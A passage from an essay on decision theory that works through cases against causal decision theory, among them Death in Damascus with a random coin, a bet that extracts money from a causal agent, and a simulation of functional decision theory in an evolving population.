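Levinstein and Soares then borrow a variation from Ahmed. Fleeing is now free, and somebody offers the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can predict whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land. She has a 50% chance of surviving if she uses the coin to choose her city, and she will certainly die without it.

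Let d be her probability that Death is in Damascus. CDT values her options as follows:

- Stay: (1 − d) × $1,000
- Flee: d × $1,000
- Buy the coin: 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499

Whatever d is, at least one of staying and fleeing is worth $500 or more, so she refuses the coin, even though she knows that she will die if she does. Fiona buys it, and so would an EDT agent.

This seems to be a more serious problem for CDT than two-boxers ending up poorer in Newcomb's problem, because here the causal agent's options are no worse than anyone else's. But Levinstein and Soares concede that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, and Schwarz doubts that most causal theorists would accept that CDT goes wrong in Ahmed's original case.

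### A bet that loses money

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a bet that a CDT agent accepts even though he can expect to lose money. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and he knows this.

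Whichever box he buys, there is a 25% chance that it contains the $3. The purchase is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 on average, and EDT and FDT recommend buying nothing. A CDT agent uses the probabilities he had before taking his own choice into account. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy nothing, box 1 or box 2. Then

- Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂
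- Box 2 contains money with probability p₀ + p₁

These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. He calculates an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying that box, so he buys it. After paying, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

A second version turns the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer foresees that he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

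The seller needs to do only slightly better than chance, which answers causal theorists who might object that nobody could predict them this well. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. The buyer values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, although the box he buys is worth only about $0.95 on average. People are predictable enough for this in some settings. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that has played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more than it has lost.

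A buyer could protect himself by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. But CDT in its usual form never strictly prefers tossing a coin to choosing a box, so the seller can still exploit a buyer who breaks ties alphabetically. The seller could also empty both boxes if she sees him toss a coin.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that CDT recommends buying a box. In the version of CDT he prefers, an act must look best given the agent's beliefs at the moment he chooses it. No option meets this condition. If the buyer is about to take one box, the other looks better, and if he is about to walk away, both boxes probably contain $3, so buying looks better. The buyer should therefore remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, he finds the money about half the time and gains $0.50 on average, which is more than an EDT agent gets by walking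 away. If she can foresee it, he has no stable choice. Schwarz finds it intuitive that declining is then better than buying, but would understand somebody who thought that there is no rational recommendation in this case. A deterministic program whose code the seller has read would always face a seller who can foresee its choice.

Other repairs keep two-boxing. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the buyer might use several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the least favourable set. He would then decline both boxes but still two-box in Newcomb's problem. He could also follow whatever plan he would have chosen on Monday, which avoids the certain loss but not the expected one. Solomon's *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* uses risk aversion to explain a related case, the Frustrater, where the agent has a safe third option. That can't help the buyer, because Oesterheld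 and Conitzer stipulate that he is risk-neutral.

Schwarz takes a case from Dmitri Gallow that is harder for Schwarz's own version of CDT. An agent takes box A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A predictor has predicted which box the agent will end up with, and has put nothing in that box, $100 in the next one, and a $100 debt in the one before. If the agent is going to swap, her present box contains the debt and the next contains nothing. If she is going to keep her box, it contains nothing and the next contains $100. Either way the next box is better by $100, so under CDT she should pay the $60 to swap. If the predictor is perfect, she loses $60, while an EDT agent keeps her box and breaks even.

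Schwarz answers that this predictor gives CDT agents worse boxes, much as Newcomb's predictor does. But the agent's box contains a debt only because the predictor predicted that she would pay to get rid of it.

### FDT in an evolving population

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, tried to settle the question by simulation. He created 10,000 agents, divided equally among those who always defect (representing CDT), those who always cooperate, and those who follow FDT. Agents met in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1.

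Before choosing, each player received a signal that identified the other's type correctly 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperated when the signal indicated another FDT agent and otherwise defected. In the first generation, the FDT agents averaged 6.8 points, against 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators. After every 100 rounds, high scorers were more likely to reproduce and low scorers more likely to die, and 0.1% of the population switched to a random type. FDT agents came to dominate the population over 750 generations.

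The result depends heavily on the signal's accuracy. At 60% or less, FDT agents never found it worthwhile to cooperate, so they behaved exactly like the defectors. FDT began to win at about 65%. When Topper started with roughly nine CDT agents for each FDT agent, FDT still took over, but only because of the random switching. The switching gradually brought the two groups closer to equal numbers, and the FDT agents then met one another often enough to start cooperating. Without it, the ratio stayed at about nine to one.

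The result depends even more on which types of agent the model includes. The model contains no agent who sends the FDT signal and then defects. In the first generation, a single impostor would have averaged 4 against defectors, 10 against cooperators and 9.4 against FDT agents. Its overall average would have been 7.8, one point higher than that of FDT agents. If impostors spread, FDT agents would learn to distrust the signal and stop cooperating. The model also leaves out agents who follow the simple rule "cooperate with your own kind". They would do as well as FDT agents without reasoning about functions.

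Topper also simulated the transparent-box problem with 3,000 agents, a 99% accurate predictor, and prizes of 10,000 and 1,000. FDT spread very quickly, as expected, because its followers average 9,910 per round and CDT's average 1,100. But causal theorists already accept these averages. The simulation favors whichever disposition is more profitable to have before the predictor fills the boxes, so it doesn't show whether a choice made afterwards should be judged by the same standard.

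### An agent with different desires

Schwarz argues that evolution could make agents cooperate by changing what they want, without giving them FDT. In the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, cooperating costs the agent $1,000 and gives the twin $1,000,000, whatever the twin does. A CDT agent will therefore cooperate if she values the twin's money more than 0.1% as much as her own. Similarly, pride can lead a CDT agent to refuse to give in to blackmail. To build a successful agent for a world like ours, Schwarz would choose a CDT agent who cares about other people. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks people practically never face that choice.

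Concern for others is a good explanation of why people who have never heard of FDT cooperate and keep their promises. But it doesn't help an agent who really is selfish, and it can't always replace a link between agents' decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten agents who can each pay $1,000 to vote, where each gets $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. A CDT agent who expects even one of the others not to vote has no reason to vote herself, however much she cares about them, because her vote would benefit nobody. If all ten follow FDT and know that they reason alike, they vote.

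### What outcomes can settle

Experiments and simulations can show which disposition earns more against a particular predictor, how often people can read one another's intentions, and whether a clever seller can take money from a given kind of agent. An engineer could therefore use them to decide whether to build an FDT agent or Schwarz's sympathetic CDT agent for a particular environment.

Payoffs can't settle what an agent should do when she sees a full box, because both sides already agree on them. Bentham's Bulldog holds that decision theories say which decisions are sensible, not which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. One reader objected that this settles the argument by definition. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse and suggests that the two sides are trying to do different things.

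The cases of the random coin and the two $1 boxes are harder to dismiss in this way, because they concern single acts. The agent who refuses the coin expects to die, and the buyer thinks his box is probably empty as soon as he has paid for it. Both chose badly by their own beliefs, regardless of which dispositions they would like to have had. But an EDT agent avoids both mistakes without treating a prediction as part of her own choice, so these cases are better evidence against the usual forms of CDT than for FDT.
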